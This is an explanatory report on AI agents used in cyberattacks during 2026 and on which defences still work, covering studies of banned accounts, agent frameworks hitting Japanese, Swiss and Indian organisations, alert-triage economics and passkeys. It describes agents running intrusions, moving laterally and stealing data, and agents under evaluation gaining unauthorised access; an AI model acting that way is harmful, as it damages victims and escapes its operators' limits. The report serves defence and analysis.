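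Errors can also build on each other. The security vendor Bricklayer notes this about the GTG-1002 campaign, even though people reviewed its results between phases. In a continuous campaign, a false entry can survive for many sessions before anyone reads it. GTG-10007 told some of its agents to require evidence for their findings, and its lab tests could show that a reported flaw didn't exist. It is harder to check in a lab whether a stolen password still works or whether a company is worth attacking.

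Testing the records on real targets gives defenders more activity to detect. Otto reports Google's view that these autonomous tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. Dekel and Fakterman also found distinct traces in the agent-run campaigns they studied, even though the agents used standard tools. According to Riley, the noise makes such systems easier to detect "for now", so attackers may learn to make them quieter.

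Repeated attempts help an attacker less when each one risks detection. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance that defenders notice it and shut the attacker out for good. If the two never happen on the same attempt, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 2 / (2 + 5), or about 29%, even with unlimited attempts. Without the risk of being shut out, the attacker would almost certainly get in eventually.

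A campaign's infrastructure can also expose it. Google learned about exploit_agent from a server its operators had left open to the internet. The longer such a server runs, the more time investigators have to find it. The records that let an agent resume its work can then show investigators whom it attacked and what it took.

The kitchen company may get little benefit from these alerts. If nobody there reads them, an agent can fail and set off an alarm every week for a year and keep trying.

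## How common agent-run attacks are

Published figures on agent-run attacks cover only the incidents that somebody noticed, investigated and chose to disclose. They leave out attacks on the kitchen company if nobody there reads its alarms.

The figures also measure different things. Many attackers may use AI in some way, for example to write a phishing email. A smaller group uses it inside a victim's network, and an even smaller group lets it run several stages in a row. The sizes of these two groups can't be reliably estimated from the size of the first.

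It also matters whether a figure counts attackers or attacks. The hacker who used agents against more than 1,200 websites in September 2026 was one attacker with about 100 victims. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 attackers use agents to try 1,200 organisations each, while the other 990 try five each by hand. That 1% would make about 71% of the attempts. So even if few criminals use agents, many of the attacks that reach a company could be agent-run.

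### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed figures come from Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, covering the year to March 2026. Every account had used AI, so the study can't show what share of attackers use it, but it is more informative about what they use it for.

Guru and colleagues took the accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned, and selected those with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. They then summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques, which produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

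| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools such as malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 6.5% figure for lateral movement represents 54 accounts. It is the clearest sign of AI use inside a network, because lateral movement only happens during an intrusion. The much higher figure for collecting data probably includes many people who had Claude write a data-stealing program but didn't use Claude in a live attack.

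The study has no figure for accounts that let AI run several attack stages in a row, partly because ATT&CK had no entry for this behavior.

The study's risk score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of separate ratings for threat profile, the model's contribution and impact. The researchers added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that one missing rating wouldn't reduce the whole score to zero, as it would for someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. A high score therefore means a case is worrying, but not necessarily that an attack took place.

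The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques stayed the same, but their mix shifted slightly. Looking up a system's user accounts became 8.9% more frequent and automated exfiltration 6.2% more frequent, while tool development fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a gradual shift from preparing attacks towards carrying them out.

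They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and in principle it could explain all of it. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 20% of both groups in the first half, it bans 200 and 100, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If it catches 20% of the low-risk group and 50% of the higher-risk group in the second half, it bans 200 and 250, and the higher-risk share rises to 56% although the attackers haven't changed. But Anthropic would have to become 2.5 times as effective at detecting higher-risk accounts, which is a large improvement for half a year, so some of the rise is probably real.

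Use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6%. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. But they may also have moved their phishing to other models or to subscription services like EvilTokens, so the fall isn't evidence that criminals send fewer AI-written emails.

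### Skill and risk

An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before comparing the two, so that they weren't partly comparing skill with itself.

One explanation is that AI now does work that used to require an expert. Mishcon de Reya agrees, arguing that lack of skill used to stop most would-be attackers but is becoming a weaker barrier. The study doesn't test this directly because it has no record of what the same people could do without AI.

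The choice of accounts may also have made skill look less important than it is. An unskilled user who asks a few vague questions about hacking probably leaves too little detail to be included in the study, while one who does something serious leaves enough. The unskilled users in the sample would then be more dangerous than unskilled users in general.

### Why the sample can't give a rate

The same problem affects any attempt to apply the study's percentages to all attackers. In this hypothetical example, attackers who use AI inside networks leave more detailed records than those who only ask for advice or code.

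| How attackers use AI | All attackers | Share with detailed records | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| For advice or code | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| Inside networks | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

Only 10% of these attackers use AI inside networks, but they make up 40% of the sample, so the study's 6.5% figure for lateral movement could be too high.

The figure could also be too low, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Nobody knows which error is larger. The study also counts each account as a separate attacker, although one person can open several.

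Anthropic supplied 11 months of the same data for the analysis of attackers' AI use in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, so that analysis is not independent confirmation. The report's other figures come from a much wider range of breaches. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time as the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before.

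Verizon links the change to AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need from months to hours. But the 31% includes every break-in through a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Two of the report's other AI figures measure employees' use of unapproved AI tools and traffic from AI bots, not agent-run attacks.

### What criminals write about AI

Criminals' own discussions are a source of evidence that doesn't depend on one AI company. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected about 373,000 posts and comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.3%, mentioned AI.

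Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards. About 62% were in the hacking community. The community that discusses attacks on banks had three mentions in total, and the one for money laundering had five. The people who build tools apparently took up AI well before those who use the tools to take money.

Mentions are a rough measure of use. Some people who discuss ChatGPT never use it in a crime, and a criminal with a working agent has little reason to tell rivals. The search also used 32 expressions, mostly product names and technical terms, so it could miss a post that just said "AI".

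Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, reached a similar conclusion from a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They found plenty of interest in AI but modest uptake. Most of the benefit went to people who could already program and used AI to check code or look things up. Beginners found ready-made attack scripts more useful than a chatbot's code. AI had made more difference in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

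The apparent conflict with the idea that AI has made skill less important may come from differences in whom the two studies covered. Guru and colleagues studied people whose use of AI was serious enough for a ban, while Hughes and colleagues looked at the wider criminal community, including many people who had tried AI and given up. AI could help a few unskilled attackers a great deal and still do little for most of them.

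The forum study also excludes state spies and serious organised crime, so it does not cover groups such as GTG-1002 and GTG-20006. It was published in March 2026, and according to its conclusion, coding by plain-language instruction was becoming more common that year. Neither forum study covers the following autumn, when reports of agent-run attacks increased sharply.

### The activity against Japan

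Beginners prefer ready-made scripts, so they could start using agents once someone packages agents in a ready-made form. Attack frameworks do this by combining agents, tools and a way to store results. Security professionals use these frameworks for authorised tests, and several have been available free online.

In autumn 2026, many Japanese companies disclosed data leaks from their websites. The security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae inferred from victims' logs that AI was probably involved. On 19 October, the company confirmed in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) that one of the servers behind the attacks ran ARTEX, an AI framework for penetration testing. The server's operators had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. The company then found six more servers that used AI mainly against Japanese companies, but cautioned that it could report only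 what it could observe.

eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) mentions eight companies that disclosed breaches. The number of confirmed victims is thus smaller than the number of targets, and a company's disclosure doesn't by itself show that an agent caused the breach.

Four days after GMO's report, Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) described three other sets of attack servers and stressed that AI's role varied widely among them. The details below come from The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

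| Activity in 2026 | What AI did | Known targets or results |
|---|---|---|
| A short period in October | 44 agents in the CyberStrikeAI framework covered the stages from reconnaissance to data theft | Checks on at least 19 organisations, including at least 16 in Japan |
| 24 days in August and September | Helped a person plan attacks and build tools | Theft of land and business records, passwords and email data from one server |
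| At least six campaigns, January to October | Helped an experienced attacker write tools | Attacks on companies' network equipment |

Only the first of the three cases used a system that ran several stages, although the news could describe all three as "AI attacks". In that case, the framework checked each of the 19 organisations for weaknesses and wrote a report in a standard format, but not all of them were necessarily victims. The researchers found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator, and they didn't know which AI models the attackers used.

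A larger figure comes from JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents. It found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Most of the servers it identified held frameworks such as ARTEX. The 1,000 servers could belong to far fewer attackers, because GMO's findings suggest that the operators set up a separate server for each campaign. JPCERT/CC started its investigation in October, so it has no earlier count with which to measure growth.

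The developers of both frameworks tried to stop the misuse. ARTEX's developer published it for learning and research and later withdrew it. But modified versions are multiplying, according to 村田 (2026) in *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは*. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that CyberStrikeAI's owner discontinued it, but independent copies stayed online.

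Some attackers also run multi-agent systems single-handedly. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, from November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. By contrast, TrendAI (2026), Trend Micro's business security division, highlighted a single agent in its review of state-linked attacks in the first half of the year. That agent carried out its own reconnaissance and lateral movement inside a victim's network. The two reports cover different kinds of attacker, so they are only weak evidence of a trend.

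### Five cases in Switzerland

Governments have begun to publish their own findings. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed cases on 24 November 2026 in a notice titled *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Two days later, the centre's director, Florian Schütz, put the total at five, of which four had succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as power or water suppliers, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption.

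The notice had described every known attack as successful. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't explained the change. The victims came forward voluntarily, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

Four of the five reported attacks succeeded, but the success rate across all attacks could be far below 80%, because organisations may not notice or report failed attempts. Suppose agents attacked 400 Swiss organisations and broke into four. If all four victims reported it, but only one of the other 396 noticed and reported a failed attempt, the agency would have the same five cases even though the real success rate was 1%.

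Schütz also said that agents "cannot get into a system" without an existing flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). The number of victims therefore depends on both how many neglected systems are online and how many attackers have agents.

The Swiss NCSC reports that the number of AI agents such as ARTEX accessible over the internet has almost doubled since October, though this measures availability rather than attacks. Britain's cyber agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to The Hacker News, and Italy's incident response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within hours. These statements suggest that such attacks increased that autumn, but they include no figures to show by how much.

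### Unauthorised payments in India

The Indian cases matter because the attackers obtained money. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and payment processors. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) explains that the attackers altered business records or approvals, and the victims' legitimate systems then made the payments.

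CERT-In didn't give the sums or name the attackers in that warning. India's cybercrime centre described unauthorised transactions worth several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million). In an earlier notice on a campaign against Indian organisations, CERT-In reported that agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours.

It is unclear how much of the fraud the agents did themselves. CERT-In calls the payment incidents "AI-assisted", which could mean agents got into the network and a person then changed the records. Its separate investigation found attack frameworks in business, government and universities, so those findings don't show what happened at the banks.

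CERT-In also reported unauthorised access by AI agents under research and evaluation. A count of agent-run intrusions may therefore include accidents, like the one at Hugging Face.

### Interests and blind spots

Nearly all the organisations that publish case reports have something to gain from them. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Hughes and colleagues warn that these companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. AI companies have mixed incentives. A report like Anthropic's on GTG-1002, which some researchers suspected was marketing, advertises a model's capabilities but also discloses that the company's product helped commit a crime.

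The Swiss and Indian reports are valuable despite their small numbers because they come from government agencies, which have no products to sell. JPCERT/CC is a non-profit, but it worked with overseas security companies on its server count, so that figure isn't entirely independent of them.

Each organisation also sees a different part of the activity. An AI company sees requests to its own models but may not learn whether an attack worked. A security company sees the damage to its clients but often has to infer AI use from traces such as the speed of the commands or the style of the code. Ordinary scripts are fast too, so investigators can mistake them for agents. They can also miss a real agent, because each action it takes can look like normal traffic, as The Hacker News notes in describing the Italian findings.

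The best evidence of AI use often comes from servers that attackers left exposed, as with exploit_agent and Trend Micro's three cases, so AI use is more likely to be detected when the attacker is careless. A well-known framework is also easier to recognise than scaffolding a group has built for itself. The published cases may therefore overrepresent people using free tools relative to skilled groups.

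Many victims never report an attack. If the kitchen company loses its customer records, its owner may keep quiet for fear of losing customers, and he may not know that an agent was involved. He would probably have to pay a specialist to find out, and that wouldn't recover the records.

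## Why defences built around separate steps struggle

Most companies try to stop attacks in progress by using separate defences for separate stages. At the kitchen company, a filter checks incoming email for phishing, the login system locks an account after too many wrong passwords, and antivirus software scans the files on each computer. Each defence can produce an alert, which somebody has to read.

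The case for defending a network this way rests on five premises:

1. An attack has to get through every stage, so stopping it at one is enough.
2. Defenders have time to respond between stages.
3. Attackers reuse their tools and infrastructure, so indicators stay useful.
4. An analyst can judge alerts one at a time.
5. The technical skill in an attack is a clue to who is behind it.

### Six chances to stop an attack

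Even with agents, an intruder who gets in still has to look around, secure a lasting foothold and reach what he wants. One successful intervention along the way can stop him. The security researcher David Bianco, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, calls this the attacker's dilemma and thinks it still favours defenders.

Defenders need to stop an attack at only one stage, but how much this helps them depends on their odds at each stage. Suppose an attack has six stages, and defenders have a 30% chance of stopping it in time at each one. If those chances are independent, about 12% of attacks (0.7^6) get through. If faster attacks cut the chance to 10% per stage, about 53% (0.9^6) get through.

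The chances of stopping an attack at each stage are rarely independent, because the same blind spot can affect every stage. Suppose a company watches half of its network closely, with a 50% chance of stopping an attack at each of six stages, and neglects the other half, where the chance is 10%. Fewer than 2% of attacks on the well-watched half succeed, compared with 53% on the neglected half. If attackers are equally likely to end up in either half, about 27% get through. That is more than twice as many as would get through if every stage had an independent 30% chance of stopping them, which is the average of the two halves.

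A stolen password can create this kind of blind spot. If an intruder uses the sales manager's password, the mail server, the file server and the customer database all record a login by the sales manager. Agents may also be better than people at finding the neglected parts of a network. Bianco points out that they can explore a network more thoroughly than would be worth a person's time, which reduces the defenders' advantage of knowing it better than the intruder.

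Repeated attempts help the attacker, but they also give defenders more chances to find the attacker's way in and close it for good. The last column of this table assumes that half of the attempts defenders stop lead them to do so.

| Chance of stopping the attack at each stage | Succeeds in one attempt | Succeeds within three attempts | Ever succeeds, if half of the failures shut him out |
|---|---|---|---|
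| 30% | 12% | 31% | 21% |
| 10% | 53% | 90% | 69% |

What defenders do after a failed attack therefore matters a great deal.

Large campaigns produce many failures to learn from. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that investigators confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of the organisations targeted by Vapor Panda, a China-linked group. In another campaign, which was partly manual and partly autonomous, an attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets. Unit 42 could confirm three successes, according to the news site IT Brew. Both counts are minimums because investigators may have missed victims.

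An organisation that blocks one attempt may still be in danger. When the first exploits failed in the campaign Unit 42 studied, the agent looked up other known flaws and chose more valuable ones to try.

### Time between the stages

A faster attack can be harder to stop even if detection stays just as good. Suppose a company's software detects 40% of an attack's stages, and someone acts on three quarters of those alerts in time. The company then has a 30% chance of stopping the attack at any given stage. If the attack moves so fast that someone acts in time on only a quarter of the alerts, that chance falls to 10%.

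A slow response can still work if the first alert comes early enough. Suppose each of the six stages ends with an alert, and an analyst needs an hour to act on one. If each stage takes four hours, any of the first five alerts gives her enough time. At 20 minutes per stage, the whole attack lasts two hours, and only the first two alerts leave her more than an hour. At ten minutes per stage, the attack lasts an hour, so even the first alert comes too late.

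Bianco writes that agents can complete the whole kill chain in minutes. The broad intrusions that investigators have described in detail took longer. The attacker in Unit 42's best-known case needed almost ten hours. That gives a team working in shifts plenty of time to respond, but an attack of that length could start and finish while the kitchen company's IT manager is away, between five in the afternoon and nine the next morning.

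### The Pyramid of Pain

Hutchins and colleagues, who developed the kill chain, assumed that attackers would have to reuse tools and infrastructure because replacing everything was too expensive. But some things are much harder to replace than others. In 2013, Bianco's Pyramid of Pain ranked indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders learn to recognise them, with the most painful losses at the top.

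| Level, from the top | What defenders recognise | What the attacker has to do | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | His way of working, such as searching mailboxes for passwords | Learn another way to reach his goal | It can suggest alternatives, but the goal still limits them |
| Tools | A particular program | Find or build another | Rebuilding may take much less labour |
| Traces | Signs a program leaves on machines or networks | Change the program or its settings | It can make many of these changes itself |
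| Domain names | A web address the program contacts | Register a new one | Little |
| Network addresses | The address of an attacker's server | Use another server | Little |
| File fingerprints | A code calculated from a file's exact contents | Make any change to the file | Almost nothing |

Agents make the biggest difference in the middle of the pyramid. The lower levels were always easy for attackers to change, but building a good tool could take a skilled programmer weeks. The Russian group GTG-20006 had agents rebuild its tools whenever security products recognised them. If that works reliably, recognising a tool will help defenders little more than recognising a file.

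The top level has held up better because someone who wants the kitchen company's customer records still has to find, access and copy them, whichever program he uses.

Bianco argues that attackers still cannot undo exposure, because once defenders detect a tool or technique, they can share what they know and block it everywhere. By the logic of his own pyramid, this is more convincing for behaviour than for tools, because blocking a program worldwide does little if attackers rebuild it for the next victim.

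Many attackers still don't rebuild their tools. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* that several spying operations used ARTEX, the free framework also used in the attacks on Japanese companies. Vapor Panda's agents ran on it too. Downloading a framework takes less effort than writing one, so defenders who learn to recognise a popular one may detect many unrelated attackers at once. This will work less well as modified versions spread.

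Summiting the Pyramid, a project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, scores detections partly by how difficult they are to evade. A company could have a detection for every technique in ATT&CK and still be badly protected if most of those detections recognised only one version of one tool.

### Harmless events that form an attack

One evening, someone logs in to the account of the kitchen company's sales manager from an unfamiliar address, searches her old email, opens a system she rarely uses and downloads a large file. It could be the manager preparing for a trade fair from a hotel, or an intruder who has her password, found a colleague's login in an old message and is now stealing the customer records.

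If each of these four events happens innocently to a given employee on one working day in 20, a system that alerts on every event will produce about eight false alarms a day in a company of forty employees. If the events are independent, all four will happen to the same employee on the same day only about once in 4,000 working days, or roughly every 15 years. The combination is therefore far more informative than any one event.

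Real events aren't independent, because a trade fair can give someone a reason to do all four. Alerting on the combination would therefore produce more false alarms than calculated here, but still far fewer than alerting on each event separately.

To see how the steps combine, a defender has to bring together records from the login system, the mail server and the customer database, which many companies keep in separate products. An agent can also move between accounts, so one event appears under the sales manager's name and the next under a colleague's.

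Some of the traffic that connects an agent's steps may look normal as well. Unit 42 warns that attackers who take over a company's own AI services can hide their instructions to agents among the messages staff send every day.

Even a definitely malicious event may reveal little about how serious the attack is. Guru and colleagues found that the highest- and lowest-risk attackers used common techniques such as credential stuffing and targeted phishing at about the same rate. An analyst who sees only a phishing email can't tell which kind of attacker sent it.

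Lateral movement is one exception. The 54 accounts in that study that used AI for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a sign of high risk. An alert about lateral movement therefore deserves attention by itself, although the intruder is already inside the network by then.

### A team that checks alerts by hand

Suppose a larger company has two analysts who spend 15 minutes on each alert. Together, they can check 64 alerts in an eight-hour day. If 50 arrive each day, they can keep up and still have time to look into anything odd.

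If more attacks double the number of alerts to 100 a day, the backlog grows by 36 a day. After ten working days, 360 alerts are waiting. Analysts who used to respond the same day now take more than five working days to reach a new alert if they read them in order. An agent could have finished its attack long before then.

The analysts could keep up by spending less than ten minutes on each alert. Bianco expects overloaded teams to do something like this, and as a result to investigate superficially, miss intrusions and leave some damage unrepaired. He gives no measurements, but based on the arithmetic, a team of the same size probably couldn't avoid this without better tools.

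The analysts could also read only the most urgent alerts. This works badly against an attack made of harmless-looking steps, though it is usually sensible, because each step produces a low-priority alert or none. A busy team ignores these alerts first, and they take the longest to judge because the analyst has to search other systems for related events.

### What it costs to have AI read every alert

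A language model can read alerts much faster than a person. SecurityWeek's *The AI Token Costs That Can Break Cybersecurity*, an opinion article by Danelle Au, a marketing executive in the security industry, estimates that sorting one alert with basic context takes about 1,000 tokens (units of text), a guided investigation takes 20,000 to 50,000, and a complex investigation by autonomous agents can use millions.

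The table applies these estimates to two invented companies. It uses a price of $3 per million tokens, which Au gives for text read by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Text the model writes costs five times as much, so actual bills would be higher.

| Work done on every alert | Cost per alert | Yearly cost at 100 alerts a day | Yearly cost at 100,000 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | $0.003 | $110 | $110,000 |
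| Guided investigation | $0.06 to $0.15 | $2,200 to $5,500 | $2.2 to $5.5 million |
| Complex investigation (2 million tokens) | $6 | $219,000 | $219 million |

Sorting alerts with a model is very cheap. At $60 an hour, an analyst who spends 15 minutes on an alert costs $15, or 5,000 times as much. But a model that sorts alerts separately has the same weakness as the analyst. It classifies an evening login and an unusual download as two minor events because nothing in the 1,000 tokens it processes for each alert connects them.

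Looking for connections between alerts costs far more. Comparing all of the roughly 5 billion pairs among 100,000 alerts, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost $15 million a day, which nobody would pay. Ordinary software can first group alerts that involve the same account or machine, and Au points out that statistical detection uses no tokens. A model then has to read only the suspicious groups, though an attack that switches accounts may be split across several groups.

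Companies might also cut the wrong costs. Au expects teams close to their spending limit to skip deep investigation of low-priority alerts. She gives no source for her cost estimates, and they will soon be out of date because prices are falling quickly (by about 80% between early 2025 and early 2026, according to the article). The large difference in cost between sorting an alert and investigating it will probably last longer.

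Mistakes also add to defenders' work. Bianco argues that an attacker can succeed even if his AI fails 95% of the time, while a 5% failure rate is too high for a defender. If a model wrongly flags 5% of 100,000 daily alerts, people have to check 5,000 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, that would keep about 156 analysts busy. Failed attempts use some of the attacker's resources too, but he doesn't have to investigate them.

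Defenders also take longer than attackers to start using AI. Bianco estimates that an attacker can set up a system in an afternoon to a few days for hundreds of dollars at most, while a large company needs months to more than a year and at least six figures. The company has to connect the system to its existing products, keep it running reliably and check that it complies with privacy law. Bianco was writing for a newsletter from Splunk, which sells security software to such companies. His figure for attackers also fits someone using a free framework better than a group that builds its own. Even so, companies have obligations that criminals don't, such as getting legal approval for their software.

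### Skill as a clue to the attacker

Investigators have often guessed who is behind an intrusion from the attacker's technical skill. A quiet attack with well-made tools suggested a state or an experienced criminal group, while clumsy attempts with downloaded scripts suggested a beginner. The guess affects how the victim responds. A company that suspects spies may watch them for a while to learn what they want, while one that expects a ransom demand will want to disconnect its servers immediately.

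Agents make this clue less reliable because they can supply skills the attacker lacks. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an unidentified attacker who used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a city's water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI had no instructions about industrial control systems, but it identified a neighbouring network that contained them.

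WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water companies, reports in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that the attacker had shown no expertise in industrial systems, yet found a possible route to them within hours of entering the office network. A few years ago, investigators might have seen the attacker's interest in these systems as a sign of a specialist group.

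Guru and colleagues found a weak link between skill and risk, which is consistent with this. When they removed skill from their risk score, the six highest-risk attackers stayed in the same order. They also note that five years earlier, the median attacker's 16 techniques might have suggested a well-funded, mature operation. The study doesn't test whether investigators could identify the attackers, so it is only indirect evidence about attribution.

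*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. The forecast comes from a company that sells protection, but it is consistent with the Mexican case.

The tools and the use of AI don't help much to identify the attacker either. Spies and attackers with no known link to them have both used ARTEX. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist of Google Threat Intelligence Group assumes that every group uses AI for at least some of its work.

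Other clues don't depend on skill, such as the choice of targets and the Chinese lunch breaks in the GTG-1002 case. An agent that works around the clock could hide the lunch breaks, but somebody still has to choose the targets.

### Missing entries in ATT&CK

Defenders can more easily look for something if they have a shared name for it. Many security products label their alerts with ATT&CK's identification numbers, and organisations use the same numbers to compare incidents. Guru and colleagues found no entry for three things that set the most dangerous attackers apart:

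- An agent that runs the whole attack chain by itself
- An agent that decides during an attack where to go next
- Actions that AI directs without any human involvement

An investigator who described an attack only by its ATT&CK numbers would therefore leave out how the steps were connected.

The study used version 18 of the catalogue, and MITRE has released two more since. Version 19, from April 2026, included an entry for attackers who use public AI services to research their targets, according to the security blog Hermes Codex. Version 20 followed on 13 October with what MITRE describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". MITRE also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, probably the campaign that Dragos investigated. According to 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, the new entries include data theft by AI agents and prompt injection (planting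 instructions that an AI system then follows).

These additions cover more of what attackers do with AI, but MITRE's summary of version 20 doesn't mention orchestration (the linking of techniques), which Guru and colleagues consider most important. They want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics, and said in June 2026 that they were discussing this with MITRE.

Orchestration fits awkwardly into a list of techniques because it is a relationship between them. Another MITRE project, Attack Flow, may suit it better. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, it turns the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence. MITRE had also started to restructure ATT&CK's detection advice before Anthropic published either the GTG-1002 case or its study of banned accounts. *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update* (Beard, 2025) reports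 that the aim was to help users connect events that might belong to one chain of behaviour.

The missing entries matter less than they might seem to, because a company that can detect lateral movement can detect it whether a person or an agent is responsible. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) similarly points out that no attacker behaved differently on the day of the spring release because the catalogue had changed. A new entry would mainly help defenders compare cases and decide which ones are urgent.

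### Noisy agents

Bianco still considers the kill chain, the Pyramid of Pain and ATT&CK valid ways to understand an attack, and he finds that AI generally hasn't given attackers fundamentally new methods. The weaknesses they exploit are mostly familiar too. WaterISAC concludes that AI makes common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit, and describes AI-enabled attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. The point about autonomy no longer fits the cases that Google and others reported in autumn 2026, but those attackers also relied heavily on known flaws.

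*The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, a newsletter piece by diffuser, is more optimistic than Bianco. It argues that developments including ATT&CK's April update and Anthropic's Mythos model may finally make it practical to stop intruders along the kill chain.

Google found that agents also tend to be easy to notice, as did Dekel and Fakterman. An agent may do more than a careful person would, at a different pace and in more places at once. Bianco expects agents to produce more log entries and network traffic, but warns that these signals arrive faster than human analysts can take them in.

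An AI agent that causes more alerts than a human intruder can be just as hard to stop if it moves fast enough. Suppose a careful human intruder causes four alerts, and a security team reads one alert in ten in time to act. If the team recognises the attack whenever it reads one of those alerts, it has about a 34% chance of stopping the intruder. An agent that worked at the same pace but caused 40 alerts would have a 98.5% chance of being stopped. But if the agent moved so fast that the team read only one alert in a hundred in time, that chance would fall to 33%.

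Traces are still useful after an attack, when speed no longer matters. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) finds that public records are enough to trace all the activity of a group of agents linked to OpenAI. Such evidence comes too late to help the first victim, but investigators can use it to warn other organisations. These warnings help most when an attacker uses the same behaviour against many targets.

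An agent that takes fewer actions and waits longer between them would trigger fewer alerts, but it would also give defenders more time to read them.

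## Which defences still work

A defence that relies on someone reading alerts gets weaker as attacks get faster, but many defences don't need anyone to react. If the server with the kitchen company's customer records accepts no connections from the sales office, neither an agent nor a curious employee can connect to it from there at any hour. Measures like this close off a path through the network. A company can also respond faster or make each attempt more expensive for the attacker.

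There is much more advice about these measures than evidence of how well they work. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends most of them but doesn't estimate how many attacks any of them stops. Some of the best evidence comes from individual attacks and tests in which a measure worked or failed.

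### Closing off a path

A passkey replaces a password with two linked cryptographic keys. The website keeps one, and the employee's phone or computer keeps the other secret. When the employee logs in, the device proves that it has the secret key without sending it. It offers that proof only to the site where the employee registered the passkey, so a fake login page gets nothing an attacker can use. Credential stuffing, which tries passwords leaked from other sites, also fails because the account has no password.

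CISA urges organisations to adopt phishing-resistant logins and remove older login methods, because an overlooked password page can still let attackers in. But the possible benefit is limited, because most intruders in Verizon's 2026 data didn't get in with stolen credentials, and stronger logins don't fix the software flaws that many of them used. They might interrupt more attacks after the initial break-in, when intruders use credentials to get further. The main drawback is inconvenience, since employees lose their phones and the company needs a recovery procedure that a stranger can't use.

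Passkeys protect the login but not the token that a service issues afterwards. The tokens in the EvilTokens phishing campaign could work for up to 90 days. A shorter lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. The table assumes that the thief copies the token at a random point in its lifetime and that nobody renews it.

| Token lifetime | Still works after 10 minutes | Still works after 34 hours |
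|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 83% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 99% | 0% |
| 90 days | Almost 100% | 98% |

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of tokens. If each token had lasted an hour, most would have expired before they finished. But short lifetimes help much less against an agent that uses each token as soon as it finds it. Many services also renew tokens automatically, so the company has to be able to cancel renewals. With short lifetimes, staff have to log in more often, and automated jobs can stop when a renewal fails.

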